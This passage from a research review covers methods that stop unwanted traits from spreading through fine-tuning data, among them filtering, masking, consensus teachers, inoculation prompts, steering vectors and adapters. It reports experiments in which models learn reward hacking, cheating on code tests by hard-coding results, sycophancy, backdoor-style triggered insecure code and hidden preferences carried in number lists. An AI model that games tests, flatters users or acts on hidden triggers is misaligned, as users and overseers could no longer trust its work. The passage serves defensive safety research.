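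Hu, Koyejo and Potts provide more direct evidence about language models by trying to recover the teacher's prompt from the number lists. They replaced the system prompt with adjustable vectors and optimized these to predict the lists. They then asked the model to put the result into words and kept the sentences that predicted the lists best. For Qwen2.5-7B, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. The method also recovered the animal from the lists of two Llama models whose students' behavior had changed very little. The lists therefore contained information that the students must have failed to learn through the usual training.

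The researchers then tried two other ways of training the students. One trained only the embedding matrix, which converts each token into the vector that enters the first layer. The other kept LoRA but added 16 random tokens or emojis to the system prompt in both training and testing. Both changes strengthened the effect and produced it in the Llama models. Transfer is more accurately described as depending on whether the trainable weights can easily imitate a change of prompt. The usual LoRA settings are only one way to make this possible, and calling the effect a LoRA artifact is too strong because training the embedding matrix does not involve LoRA.

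Results from OpenAI's models can't settle the question, because researchers fine-tune them through OpenAI's service and the company does not disclose its method. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that the effect has been much more consistent in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models than in open ones. OpenAI may use LoRA, in which case the results would be compatible with their claim. Customers can still get the effect with a commercial product, as the paraphrase experiment showed. Nief and colleagues also studied only harmless preferences for animals, trees and bands, so it is unknown whether the transfer of misalignment is equally fragile.

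### Transfer between different models

The need for a shared base model also has exceptions. Draganov and colleagues found that preferences could pass between models with different bases through answers to a broad range of ordinary questions. But Gisler and colleagues point out that some associations with those preferences remained in the answers after filtering. A model with a different base could have picked up those associations from the meaning of the text.

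A method by Aden-Ali and colleagues doesn't need a teacher to write anything. It starts with existing preference data, in which each prompt x comes with a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. A model scores each pair by how much a system prompt s, such as one that demands flattery, increases its preference for the better answer:

[log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

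The trainer keeps only the pairs with the highest scores, after adjusting for length. Individually, these pairs appear unrelated to the system prompt.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to promote sycophancy, and another 25,000 to promote misalignment. They trained five models on each selection, four of them unrelated to the scoring model. All five showed more of the intended trait than both the original models and models trained on randomly chosen pairs. Different models must therefore represent the differences between these answers in similar ways, unlike the accidental connections behind the number lists. In principle, a trainer could also use such scores to find and discard examples that favor an unwanted trait.

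## Editing, filtering and diluting the training text

The most direct way to keep an undesired trait out of a model is to remove it from the training text. In the running example, a trainer could have a language model translate the Spanish answers into English and keep the capitals. To do this, the trainer must recognize the undesired trait and remove it without removing the desired one.

### Removing documents

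In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of pretraining data and tried to keep everything else, including ordinary biology. They tested the result with questions about virology and related subjects, which are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Their filter used a list of key terms that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on these subjects. The researchers removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which amounted to 8.4% of the pretraining text. For the last 50 billion tokens of training, one version of the filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those the classifier labeled harmless, which reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

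The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did no worse on general tests, and they scored near chance on the threat questions when they had to rate each possible answer separately. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the removed subjects, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard but did not bring back the filtered knowledge. This suggests the filtered models had never learned most of it.

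However, a filtered model could still use the information when the prompt supplied it. Filtering also seems to work less well for tendencies than for knowledge. In earlier studies by other researchers, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, whereas a model can be toxic without any precise knowledge. They did not test this explanation. Most of the undesired traits discussed so far are tendencies, so filtering may work less well on them.

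### Removing tokens

Removing whole documents also removes a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from a model's training data but keep biology. Their document classifier marked 18% of web documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Many of the other documents contained a few medical tokens, which a document filter would miss.

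They therefore trained a classifier to mark individual tokens. To create its training labels, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the features of an existing model that respond to medical text, then scored each token by how strongly it activated those features. They either masked the marked tokens in the loss, so that the model still saw them but wasn't trained to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

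To measure the effect, they took a filtered model trained with an amount of computation C and estimated the amount C′ with which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well. The slowdown is

C / C′

It also grew with model size, and for the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for replacing tokens. Prediction loss may exaggerate the advantage of token filtering, which acts directly on the loss, but other tests also showed an advantage. Token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the usual causes of botulism in adults. The models lost only a little of their ability in biology.

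The models with replaced tokens learned to refuse health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and they rarely refused other questions. After document filtering, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models with replaced tokens could recognize medical questions without knowing medicine because they only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. These models were worse at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a trainer could not easily teach them different behavior for each.

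Flipping even a small share of the labels at random made token filtering much less effective. Marking more tokens as medical can compensate, but it also removes more useful text. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about a tenth as effective as filtering from the start.

The classifier also labels a token by its topic, which may differ from what a model learns from it. For example, a model can learn that "City 50337" is Paris from the distances to it, even though none of them states this. In the running example, a token filter would be useless because the same tokens are both Spanish and in capitals.

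### Keeping text in view without training the model to write it

Masked tokens remain in the context, so a model can still learn from them indirectly. This is a disadvantage if the trainer wants the model to be ignorant of the masked content. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, restoring the medical knowledge took about four times as much fine-tuning after replacement as after masking. But masking can be useful if the trainer wants the model to understand a kind of text without writing it, for example to recognize abuse.

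Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, use masking for this purpose. They minimize

−Σ log p(harmless token) − Σ f(risky token)

where each probability depends on all the preceding text, including the risky tokens. With masking, f is zero. In another version, f is log(1 − p), which penalizes the model for giving a risky token a high probability. In both versions, the model still has to predict the harmless tokens that follow the risky ones, and it can do this better if it understands them.

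In one test, researchers fine-tuned OLMo 1B, a small open model, on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as risky. They then asked the model questions that contained those names.

| Training | Answers that name an author | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Names penalized | 1.5% | 22.3% |

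The models learned most of the facts but wrote "she" or "he" instead of the name, or left out the subject. The researchers conclude that removing the incentive to write the names is enough to discourage their use. That can't be the whole explanation, because the masked model used names far less often than it did before training. Training on the other tokens must have favored sentences without names.

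They also continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B on text, about 5% of which was toxic Reddit posts. With either version of the method, a classifier reading the model's internal state recognized toxic comments better than after ordinary training on the same text, and the model wrote less toxic text. Training only on the harmless sentences from these posts did not improve recognition. The model predicted harmless Reddit posts less well with the penalty than with masking, so the penalty may also discourage acceptable text that resembles the risky kind. The researchers did not train a model from scratch this way. The method also needs a label for each risky token or passage. Labeling is easy for names but hard for a trait like carelessness, which may depend on what an answer leaves out.

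### Rewriting the text

Rewriting can separate traits that share the same tokens, such as the language and the capitals in the capitalized Spanish text, which translation would separate. Each training example needs at least one call to a language model and a check that the rewrite kept the content, like the grading Tan and colleagues used when they made the Spanish answers.

Changing a text's style can't remove a trait that comes from its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, training on it still caused some misalignment. The model that does the rewriting can also add its own traits. A teacher model's preference for dolphins passed to a student trained on its paraphrases, even when they were faithful to the original text.

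O'Brien and colleagues tried the reverse, keeping the subject but making the facts wrong. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the documents about biological threats with subtle or obvious errors, then added these versions to the training text. Adding them worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well. They had removed many easily guessed questions from the original four-choice test, where always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, but some may have remained.

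### Tracing a hidden trait to its source

Filtering and rewriting both depend on someone recognizing the trait in the text. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Data attribution looks for harmful examples by their effect on the model and ignores their meaning. It estimates the influence of a training example z on a behavior as

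∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(behavior)

Here L is the loss and H describes how the loss curves as the weights change. Without H, the formula is the same product that predicts how learning one token changes another. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether such scores could find the numbers that carry a preference for an animal. They compared EK-FAC, an approximation of the full formula, with two methods that use the angle between the gradients and need less computation. They tested three animals in each of three open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

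Weckbecker and colleagues trained one student on the highest-scoring tenth of the data and another on the lowest-scoring tenth. They divided the difference between the students' preferences by the effect of training on all the data, so 1 means the scores separated the data about as well as one could hope. When EK-FAC scored individual tokens, the result ranged from 0.25 to 1.30. When it scored whole number lists, it often worked in Qwen2.5-3B but hardly at all in OLMo-3-7B, except for dogs. The methods that needed less compute had no significant effect in more than a third of the tests. The researchers could not explain why a method worked for one animal or model and not another.

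Divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different favorite animals would write different numbers, usually gave a better signal. But finding them requires versions of the teacher with other preferences, which a trainer who receives data from outside is unlikely to have. Attribution doesn't need these teachers, but it needs examples of the unwanted behavior, and the researchers computed their scores from a model that already had the preference. Attribution could therefore help trace a known problem, but it is much less useful for finding an unknown one.

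### Keeping what several sources agree on

A trainer with data from several suppliers may not have to identify the trait at all. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, assume that datasets collected for the same task teach the same skill but have different side effects. They fine-tune a separate teacher on each dataset, then have the teachers jointly write new answers to all the training prompts. For each next token v, the simplest rule takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives it:

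score(v) = min over teachers of p(v)

The scores, rescaled to add up to 1, determine the next token. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on the new answers.

Suppose one supplier's answers are in capitalized Spanish and another's are in capitalized German. The teacher trained on the Spanish answers gives "VENDIÓ" a probability of 0.70, "SOLD" 0.20, "sold" 0.09 and the German "VERKAUFTE" 0.01. The teacher trained on the German answers gives the same probabilities with the Spanish and German words swapped. Taking the lower of the two probabilities for each word leaves 0.20 for "SOLD", 0.09 for "sold" and 0.01 for each foreign word. After rescaling so that these sum to 1, "SOLD" has a probability of about 0.65, although neither supplier's data contained it.

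Narang and colleagues combined two datasets that both taught a model to end its answers with a joke. One also carried a preference for pandas hidden in lists of numbers, and the other a preference for eagles. When they applied a variant of the rule that keeps only the changes from the original model that all the teachers share, the student ended 86% of its answers with a joke, while its preference for the two animals rose by only 0.55 percentage points in total.

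In another experiment, four teachers learned to classify requests to a voice assistant, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The students classified 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the original model, and gave bad medical advice in at most 5% of their answers about health. Students trained on simply pooled datasets gave bad advice more often.

Requiring all the teachers to agree also removes a useful behavior if even one dataset lacks it. When only three of four datasets taught the joke, the minimum rule eliminated it. Requiring only three teachers to agree restored it in 104 of 128 answers. But in the medical experiment, when three teachers had learned to give bad advice, the same looser rule allowed 36 bad answers out of 80.

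The method therefore depends on the skill being more widespread among the sources than any side effect. The experiments were designed to guarantee this, and some of the medical teachers differed only in their random seeds, so it is unclear whether real suppliers' data would be varied enough. One supplier could also pose as several. The method takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, since every source needs its own teacher and all the teachers must run to generate each token of the new data, but the finished model takes no more compute to run.

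### Diluting bad data with good

When a trainer can't find the bad examples in a dataset, adding good ones often reduces their effect. Wang and colleagues, who identified the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, varied the share of wrong answers in sets of 6,000 examples. The share at which misalignment appeared ranged from 25% to 75%, depending on the data. But the persona feature became active at 5%, when the models still passed every test of their behavior, so diluted data may still change a model in ways that such tests miss.

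In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding good data sometimes made the effect of bad data stronger. In one case, a teacher told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that an ordinary teacher had written in reply to requests with other names or none. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on only the original lists for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

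The explanation Clarke and colleagues propose resembles the earlier example of two features that always occur together. In the original lists, the name and the number task always coincide, so the data don't determine which of them goes with German. The task is the larger feature, so it gets most of the credit, and the tendency doesn't show in conversations without number lists. The added lists have the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the name is

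1 / (1 + c/n_bad + c/(a + q · n_good))

n_bad and n_good are the numbers of bad and good examples, and q is 1 if the good examples match the bad ones in everything but the name and the trait, and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the share is 3% for 5,000 bad examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 matching good ones. The formula doesn't explain why a Gemma model learned the trait from 50,000 bad examples without any good ones.

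The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. Fine-tuning on outdated bird names can make a model write as if it lived in the 19th century. Adding modern bird names to the training text raised the rate of such answers from 8% to 72% when the prompt contained the name that had accompanied the outdated bird names. In a test with examples of reward hacking, adding good examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% under the system prompt that had accompanied the reward-hacking examples. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed close to the original model's.

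The good data usually had to resemble the bad data to strengthen its effect. When general instructions replaced the ordinary number lists, the model gave no German answers, though misalignment increased slightly in the reward-hacking test. Earlier studies that Clarke and colleagues cite found that clean data weakened an effect or made no difference, so strengthening is probably unusual. Still, a trainer who tests a suspicious dataset by itself may wrongly conclude that it is safe to mix with others. When the researchers removed the names from all the requests, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment. They suggest removing such marks of a dataset's origin before mixing it with others, but they have not tested this as a defense.

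## Supplying the unwanted trait during training so that the weights need not learn it

A trainer can also leave the training answers unchanged and give the model a separate reason to expect the unwanted trait. In the running example, the trainer could put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." before every training example and remove it after training. With this prompt the model already expects Spanish, so it learns very little from the Spanish in the answers. It doesn't expect capitals, so it still learns to use them. Researchers call this inoculation. A steering vector or an additional set of weights can take the place of the prompt.

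### Why an expected trait teaches the model little

Suppose, as a simplification, that the model chooses the language and the case of each word separately, and that it initially gives Spanish and capitals a probability of 0.01 each. For either choice, the gradient of the loss on the score (or logit) of the right option is

p − 1

where p is the probability of that option. This is the error signal described earlier with the opposite sign, so a more negative gradient means a stronger push to raise the score.

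| Training prompt | Probability of Spanish | Gradient for Spanish | Probability of capitals | Gradient for capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.99 |

The Spanish prompt makes the push towards Spanish about 50 times weaker and leaves the push towards capitals unchanged. The same thing happens with whole words. Under an ordinary prompt, the most likely word after "NATALIA" is "sold", so training mostly moves probability from "sold" to "VENDIÓ", which changes both language and case. Under the Spanish prompt, the most likely word is "vendió", which differs from "VENDIÓ" only in case.

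The two choices are less separate in a real model, and small updates can still add up over many training steps. The calculation also relies on the assumption that capitals learned under the Spanish prompt carry over to other prompts.

Tan and colleagues tested the role of expectation by first training Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then trained it on more German answers and checked whether it still spoke Spanish as Bob. If the system prompt in this second stage was "You are a helpful assistant.", the model now spoke German as Bob too. If it was "You are Alice.", the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. The Alice prompt gave no such protection to a model that had skipped the first stage, so the prompt worked only if the model had already learned to associate it with German. The results were less consistent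 in a version with Spanish and capital letters, where a name that the model associated with capital letters worked less well than a direct instruction to use them.

### Results with inoculation prompts

The method mostly worked on the running example. When trained with the Spanish prompt, GPT-4.1 almost never answered UltraChat prompts in Spanish and still often wrote in capitals, though less than after ordinary fine-tuning. When trained with the prompt "You always capitalize your responses.", it almost never wrote in capitals and still answered in Spanish.

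Tan and colleagues give exact rates for Qwen2.5-7B, which they tested under two system prompts not used for inoculation. The table shows how often the model's answers had one trait without the other.

| Training | Test prompt | Capitalized English | Uncapitalized Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | Helpful assistant | 1% | 3% |
| No inoculation | Helpful and concise | 2% | 0% |
| Inoculated against Spanish | Helpful assistant | 35% | 4% |
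| Inoculated against Spanish | Helpful and concise | 75% | 0% |
| Inoculated against capitals | Helpful assistant | 0% | 100% |
| Inoculated against capitals | Helpful and concise | 0% | 96% |

Keeping the Spanish was evidently easier than keeping the capitals, and two similar test prompts gave very different rates of capitalized English. Testing with only one prompt could therefore make the method look much better or worse than it is.

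Trainers can also inoculate only part of a dataset. In another experiment, half of the arithmetic answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 answered UltraChat prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers put the Spanish prompt before only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French. Inoculating the French half had the opposite result. A trainer who can tell the two halves apart could instead delete one, but inoculation lets the model still learn other things from those examples.

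The researchers then tried the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and the odd artistic tastes mentioned earlier. It greatly reduced misalignment in all three, and when the prompt was absent, the models still showed the narrow behavior from their training data. As with other experiments on a narrow trait and its wider effects, a method that blocked all generalization would also have done well on this test. The language experiments are better evidence of selectivity because both traits spread without inoculation.

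The prompt's success with the artistic tastes is surprising, since a malicious assistant has no obvious reason to like out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model takes such answers as a sign of ill intent, which the prompt already accounts for. They also think the user's request acted as an inoculation prompt in the original experiments, where insecure code did less harm when the user asked for it for a security class.

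### What the prompt has to say

Tan and colleagues compared four prompts in training on insecure code to test whether any unusual prompt would reduce emergent misalignment. If so, the explanation would have to be that the model had tied its new behavior to the training context. The general prompt about a malicious assistant reduced emergent misalignment, as did a specific prompt about a model whose code often has a subtle error. A placebo that resembled the specific prompt but didn't mention errors did not reduce it, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

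The prompt doesn't need to identify the harmful examples. In one dataset, 6,000 requests contained a secret trigger and received insecure code, while another 6,000 had no trigger and received secure code. Without inoculation, the model became misaligned whenever the trigger was present. A system prompt describing an assistant that is malicious only "when an unusual token is in the user prompt" largely prevented this, even though it didn't specify the token. Prompts that described malice without mentioning a trigger were much less effective.

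Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Calling the assistant "malicious" nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, but calling it "evil" had much less effect. In a preliminary test with number lists from an owl-loving teacher, prompts about loving owls and about hating owls both stopped the preference from spreading, but a prompt about loving birds did not. For this trait, mentioning owls seems to have mattered more than describing the right attitude toward them.

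In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied which prompts work best. They used four kinds of training data:

- **Cheating on code.** Every solution passed the one test shown in the problem by hard-coding its result. The best inoculation prompts asked for code that works only on that test. After training with two of the four prompts, Qwen2-7B wrote more correct solutions than before fine-tuning, although its training data consisted entirely of cheating.
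- **A misleading correlation.** Restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambiance always had high scores in training, and the test data had the opposite pattern. The best prompt, which described the correlation, recovered most of the accuracy that Llama 3 8B would otherwise have lost.
- **Sycophancy.** These were Azarbal and colleagues' greatest-common-divisor problems, in which the user is always right. Prompts asserting that the user's answer was correct usually reduced sycophancy, often at a small cost in accuracy on such problems.
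- **Toxic replies.** The training answers were persuasive but insulting Reddit comments. Four of five prompts that asked for a mean or harassing reply made the model less toxic than adding a safety instruction at test time did, and slightly more persuasive.

Prompts on irrelevant subjects did much worse in these experiments. In the sycophancy data, prompts that asked for praise reduced the model's praise of the user but usually didn't stop it from confirming wrong answers. Each prompt therefore acted on the trait it described, even though praise and agreement always occurred together in training. Wording also mattered, since "Behave as if the above solution is correct." worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

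Wichers and colleagues propose choosing a prompt by how strongly it elicits the unwanted behavior before fine-tuning. The correlation between this strength and the success of the inoculation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the prompts worked even though none of them made Qwen2-7B cheat before fine-tuning. That model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have learned to follow the prompts during fine-tuning. A prompt can also make a training answer much more likely but still too unlikely for the model to write.

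### Costs and limits of prompting

The trainer has to know what the unwanted trait is to describe it. If only some of the data shows the trait, the trainer may also put the prompt before examples that don't show it. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks when they used the prompt with clean data, although in one setting the model became worse at following instructions. Preliminary experiments also suggested that inoculation becomes less effective in longer training runs, perhaps because the model gradually stops treating the prompt as an instruction. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to show the unwanted behavior when asked.

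Inoculation can also weaken the desired trait, as it did with GPT-4.1's capitals. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a version intended to reduce this problem by using the inoculation prompt only for examples that show both traits and giving clean examples a mixture of neutral, unrelated and negated prompts.

Tan, Wichers and their colleagues studied only training on answers that had already been written. In reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers, a prompt that permits cheating may lead it to try cheating more often. Riché and colleagues report that Azarbal and colleagues avoided this by having the model write answers under a prompt that discouraged misbehavior, then training it on those answers under a prompt that encouraged misbehavior.

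The best evidence that inoculation works in realistic reinforcement learning comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues. They reported in 2025 that a prompt presenting reward hacking as acceptable reduced emergent misalignment from the hacking by 75% to 90% in production training. The models could still learn to reward hack, so the prompt mainly kept the hacking from changing their wider character.

### A new token with a meaning learned in advance

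The experiment with Alice and Bob suggests that a developer could teach a model what an inoculation prompt means before using it. The midtraining experiments of O'Brien, Young and colleagues are based on this idea, and use a new token to mark the special context for unsafe behavior. Because the token has no earlier associations, the developer controls what the model learns about it. The developer can also prevent the finished model from putting itself in that context by writing the token.

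The researchers continued pretraining Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave in "quarantine" mode and behave well otherwise. To limit forgetting, they mixed in an equal amount of earlier pretraining text. After ordinary conversation training, they fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 examples of risky financial, medical and sports advice, with system prompts that placed it in quarantine mode. In four of the five versions of this data, the answers also had a harmless style: German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or poetic language.

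Without the token at test time, the model gave misaligned answers to 21% of new questions in the training subjects and 17% on the wider tests. The figures were 49% and 41% for a model trained with the same system prompts but without the documents or the new token. The styles spread to new prompts, although capitals and poetic language spread less than with an ordinary inoculation prompt. Ordinary prompting also prevented misaligned answers better in the training subjects and about equally well on the wider tests, so the much more resource-intensive method had no overall advantage here.

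Part of the improvement didn't depend on describing unsafe behavior. The researchers trained other models on documents describing harmless or good behavior in quarantine mode, such as relating every question to baking. These models were less misaligned than the model trained without documents, by an average of 9 percentage points in the training subjects and 13 points elsewhere.

More documents did not always help. In a separate series of models, 10 million tokens had little effect and 300 million worked best. With 1.8 billion, misalignment in the training subjects rose again from 26% to 38%. One possible reason is negation neglect, as with the examples of misbehavior marked as forbidden. The method was unreliable at the two other model sizes, 30 and 550 billion parameters, although the larger model became less misaligned on the wider tests. The researchers had tuned their settings only for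 the 120-billion-parameter model, so model size, poorly chosen settings or both could explain the unreliability.

In reinforcement learning that rewarded only dangerous advice, the new token prevented wider misalignment more consistently across runs than prompting did, but only when the documents covered several kinds of unsafe behavior. Prompting did better when the reward also depended on following formatting instructions. In that case, the model with the new token partly associated misalignment with the formatting instructions and became more misaligned when a test question included them.

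### Supplying the trait with a steering vector

Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in 2025, which supplies the trait through the model's activations and so doesn't need a prompt during fine-tuning. Like the teacher vector in subliminal learning, the steering vector v is a difference between average activations. It is the average over answers written under prompts that encourage the trait, minus the average over answers written under prompts that discourage it. During fine-tuning, the trainer adds αv to the residual stream at one layer, where α sets the strength, and stops adding it when training ends.

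Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared this method with inoculation prompts on Qwen2.5-7B. The training answers were malicious. In one version they were also in capitals, so that the researchers could measure each method's effect on a harmless trait. They set both methods to a strength that kept about half of the capitalization. The "evil" score is a judge's rating from 0 to 100. The last two rows describe the untrained model on the uncapitalized version of the data.

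| Measure | No intervention | Prompts | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" score after training | 91.9 | 31.5 | 37.5 |
| Capitalization after training | 99.4% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Loss on the training answers | 3.70 | 3.36 | 3.97 |
| Push along the "evil" direction | +0.012 | +0.002 | −0.021 |

Higher strengths almost completely prevented the malicious behavior, but they also blocked the capitals. These experiments trained the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers, which made prompting suppress other traits more than it otherwise would. The prompts were also drawn at random from a set of three. A single fixed prompt protects better against the unwanted trait but also suppresses more of the harmless one.

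The third row shows that the prompts made the answers less surprising, which fits the explanation of inoculation prompts. That explanation doesn't fit the vector, because the vector made the answers more surprising. Only weak steering lowered the loss, yet stronger steering protected the model better. The last row suggests why. Suppose the model predicts the training answers best when its activations are 2 units along the "evil" direction. If the vector supplies 1 unit, training still pushes the weights to add another. If it supplies 5, training pushes the weights to subtract 3, so once the vector is removed, the model is less malicious than it was before training.

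The researchers found signs of this overshoot. The steered model's own activations ended up further from the "evil" direction than the original model's. When they continued training an already strongly malicious model on malicious answers, steering lowered its score by 61 points compared with unprotected training, while the set of three prompts lowered it by less than 1 point. On a less malicious model, a single fixed prompt did somewhat better than the set but still much worse than steering.

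Overshoot is only part of the explanation. When the researchers removed the part of the gradient along the "evil" direction during steered training, the score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, so most of the protection remained. Removing it made no difference with prompts. The size of the gradient shift also didn't predict how well the methods worked across six traits and four models. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the shift was smaller with prompts, but the "evil" score after training was 0.9 with prompts and 55.8 with steering.

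A vector for one trait can also affect others. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three Qwen and Llama models that they fine-tuned to hallucinate or to be sycophantic. Steering hardly changed the models' scores on the MMLU exam questions or the coherence of their answers, but it changed how often they complied with harmful requests.

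With the hallucination vector at full strength, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance on the HarmBench safety test fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while its hallucination score remained at 77.3%. The vector affected refusals much more than hallucination. This is partly because fine-tuning on hallucinated answers had made the models much more compliant, and steering may have counteracted that. The sycophancy vector had smaller, mixed effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on another safety test fell. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

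### Comparing methods in nine setups

The trait can also come from the removable LoRA addition described earlier, which Riché and colleagues call an inoculation adapter. Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt can become a cue that brings the trait back. This is one reason to prefer the adapter, which is removed before the model is released.

An adapter at full strength may also suppress some of the desired trait, so the researchers made two variants. A gated adapter has small trainable switches that reduce its contribution, depending on the token. A complementary gated adapter also applies these switches in reverse to the addition that the trainer will keep, so that this addition contributes more when the adapter contributes less.

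They compared these three versions with four existing methods in nine setups, in which both traits would normally spread to new prompts.

| Model | Desired trait | Undesired trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating how confident it is | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Citing academic sources | Emergent misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical vocabulary | Emergent misalignment from financial advice |
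| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Capitals |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Emergent misalignment from sports advice |
| Qwen3 32B | Advertising products | Emergent misalignment from sports advice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Capitals | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B, without instruction training | Capitals | Sycophancy |

Some traits are more common or easier to learn than others, so the researchers rescaled the rates before averaging. For the desired trait, the score was

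(D_method − D_before) / (D_clean − D_before)

where D is the rate of the desired trait and D_clean is the rate after training on answers without the undesired trait. For the undesired trait, they used the corresponding fraction with plain fine-tuning on the mixed data as the reference. They limited both scores to between 0 and 1.

On average, the basic adapter suppressed the undesired trait strongly but kept less of the desired one than prompting or steering did. The gated adapter kept about as much of the desired trait as steering and suppressed the undesired one more. The complementary version kept about as much of the desired trait as plain fine-tuning and suppressed the undesired one about as much as steering. The three adapters had the best observed trade-offs, followed by prompting and steering. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which removes directions linked to the unwanted trait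 from the activations during training, did worse than the adapters on average, and the KL penalty did worst.

The results varied a lot between setups. For example, when the traits were French and misalignment from sports advice, the basic and gated adapters suppressed misalignment more than prompting did and kept about as much French, but the complementary version was no better than prompting. The averages have wide confidence intervals, so the size of the adapters' advantage is uncertain, and the ranking may not hold in other setups.

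The researchers gave the existing methods some help. In the four setups with emergent misalignment, they counted only the best of three variants of prompting and steering, and in every setup they chose the best of three strengths for the KL penalty. By contrast, they used the first adapter they trained each time. But they tried steering at only two strengths, and in Grant and colleagues' experiments the strength determined how much of each trait remained. An intermediate strength might have given steering a better trade-off.

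Two controls suggest that an adapter works by supplying the trait. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size had no effect, and one trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the undesired trait much less than one trained on the undesired trait itself. The latter also usually lowered the initial loss on the mixed data. Adapters trained on general conversations worked about as well as ones trained on the same prompts as the mixed data, so a developer could reuse one adapter for several tasks.

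### Traits that a prompt cannot elicit

Inoculation prompting is least reliable when the model can't or won't follow the prompt. Riché and colleagues included three such cases in their comparison. In one, they trained Llama 3.1 70B on 50,000 French answers written in a cipher. The cipher moves the first letter of each word 7 places forward in the alphabet, the next letter 8 places, and so on, so "chat" becomes "jpjd". The model couldn't write in this cipher on request, so a prompt that explained the rule did little to make the training answers more predictable.

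The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French, but not to learn the cipher, from training answers written entirely in enciphered French. Plain fine-tuning taught it some of the cipher. On a scale from 0 to 1, the French in its deciphered answers scored close to 0 for quality after 5,000 examples and above 0.20 after 50,000. Inoculation prompting did not prevent this. The researchers also tried three kinds of adapter, each of which had already learned the cipher from other text, so French was the main thing left for the new weights to learn. With each kind, the model learned to answer in French and did not reliably learn the cipher.

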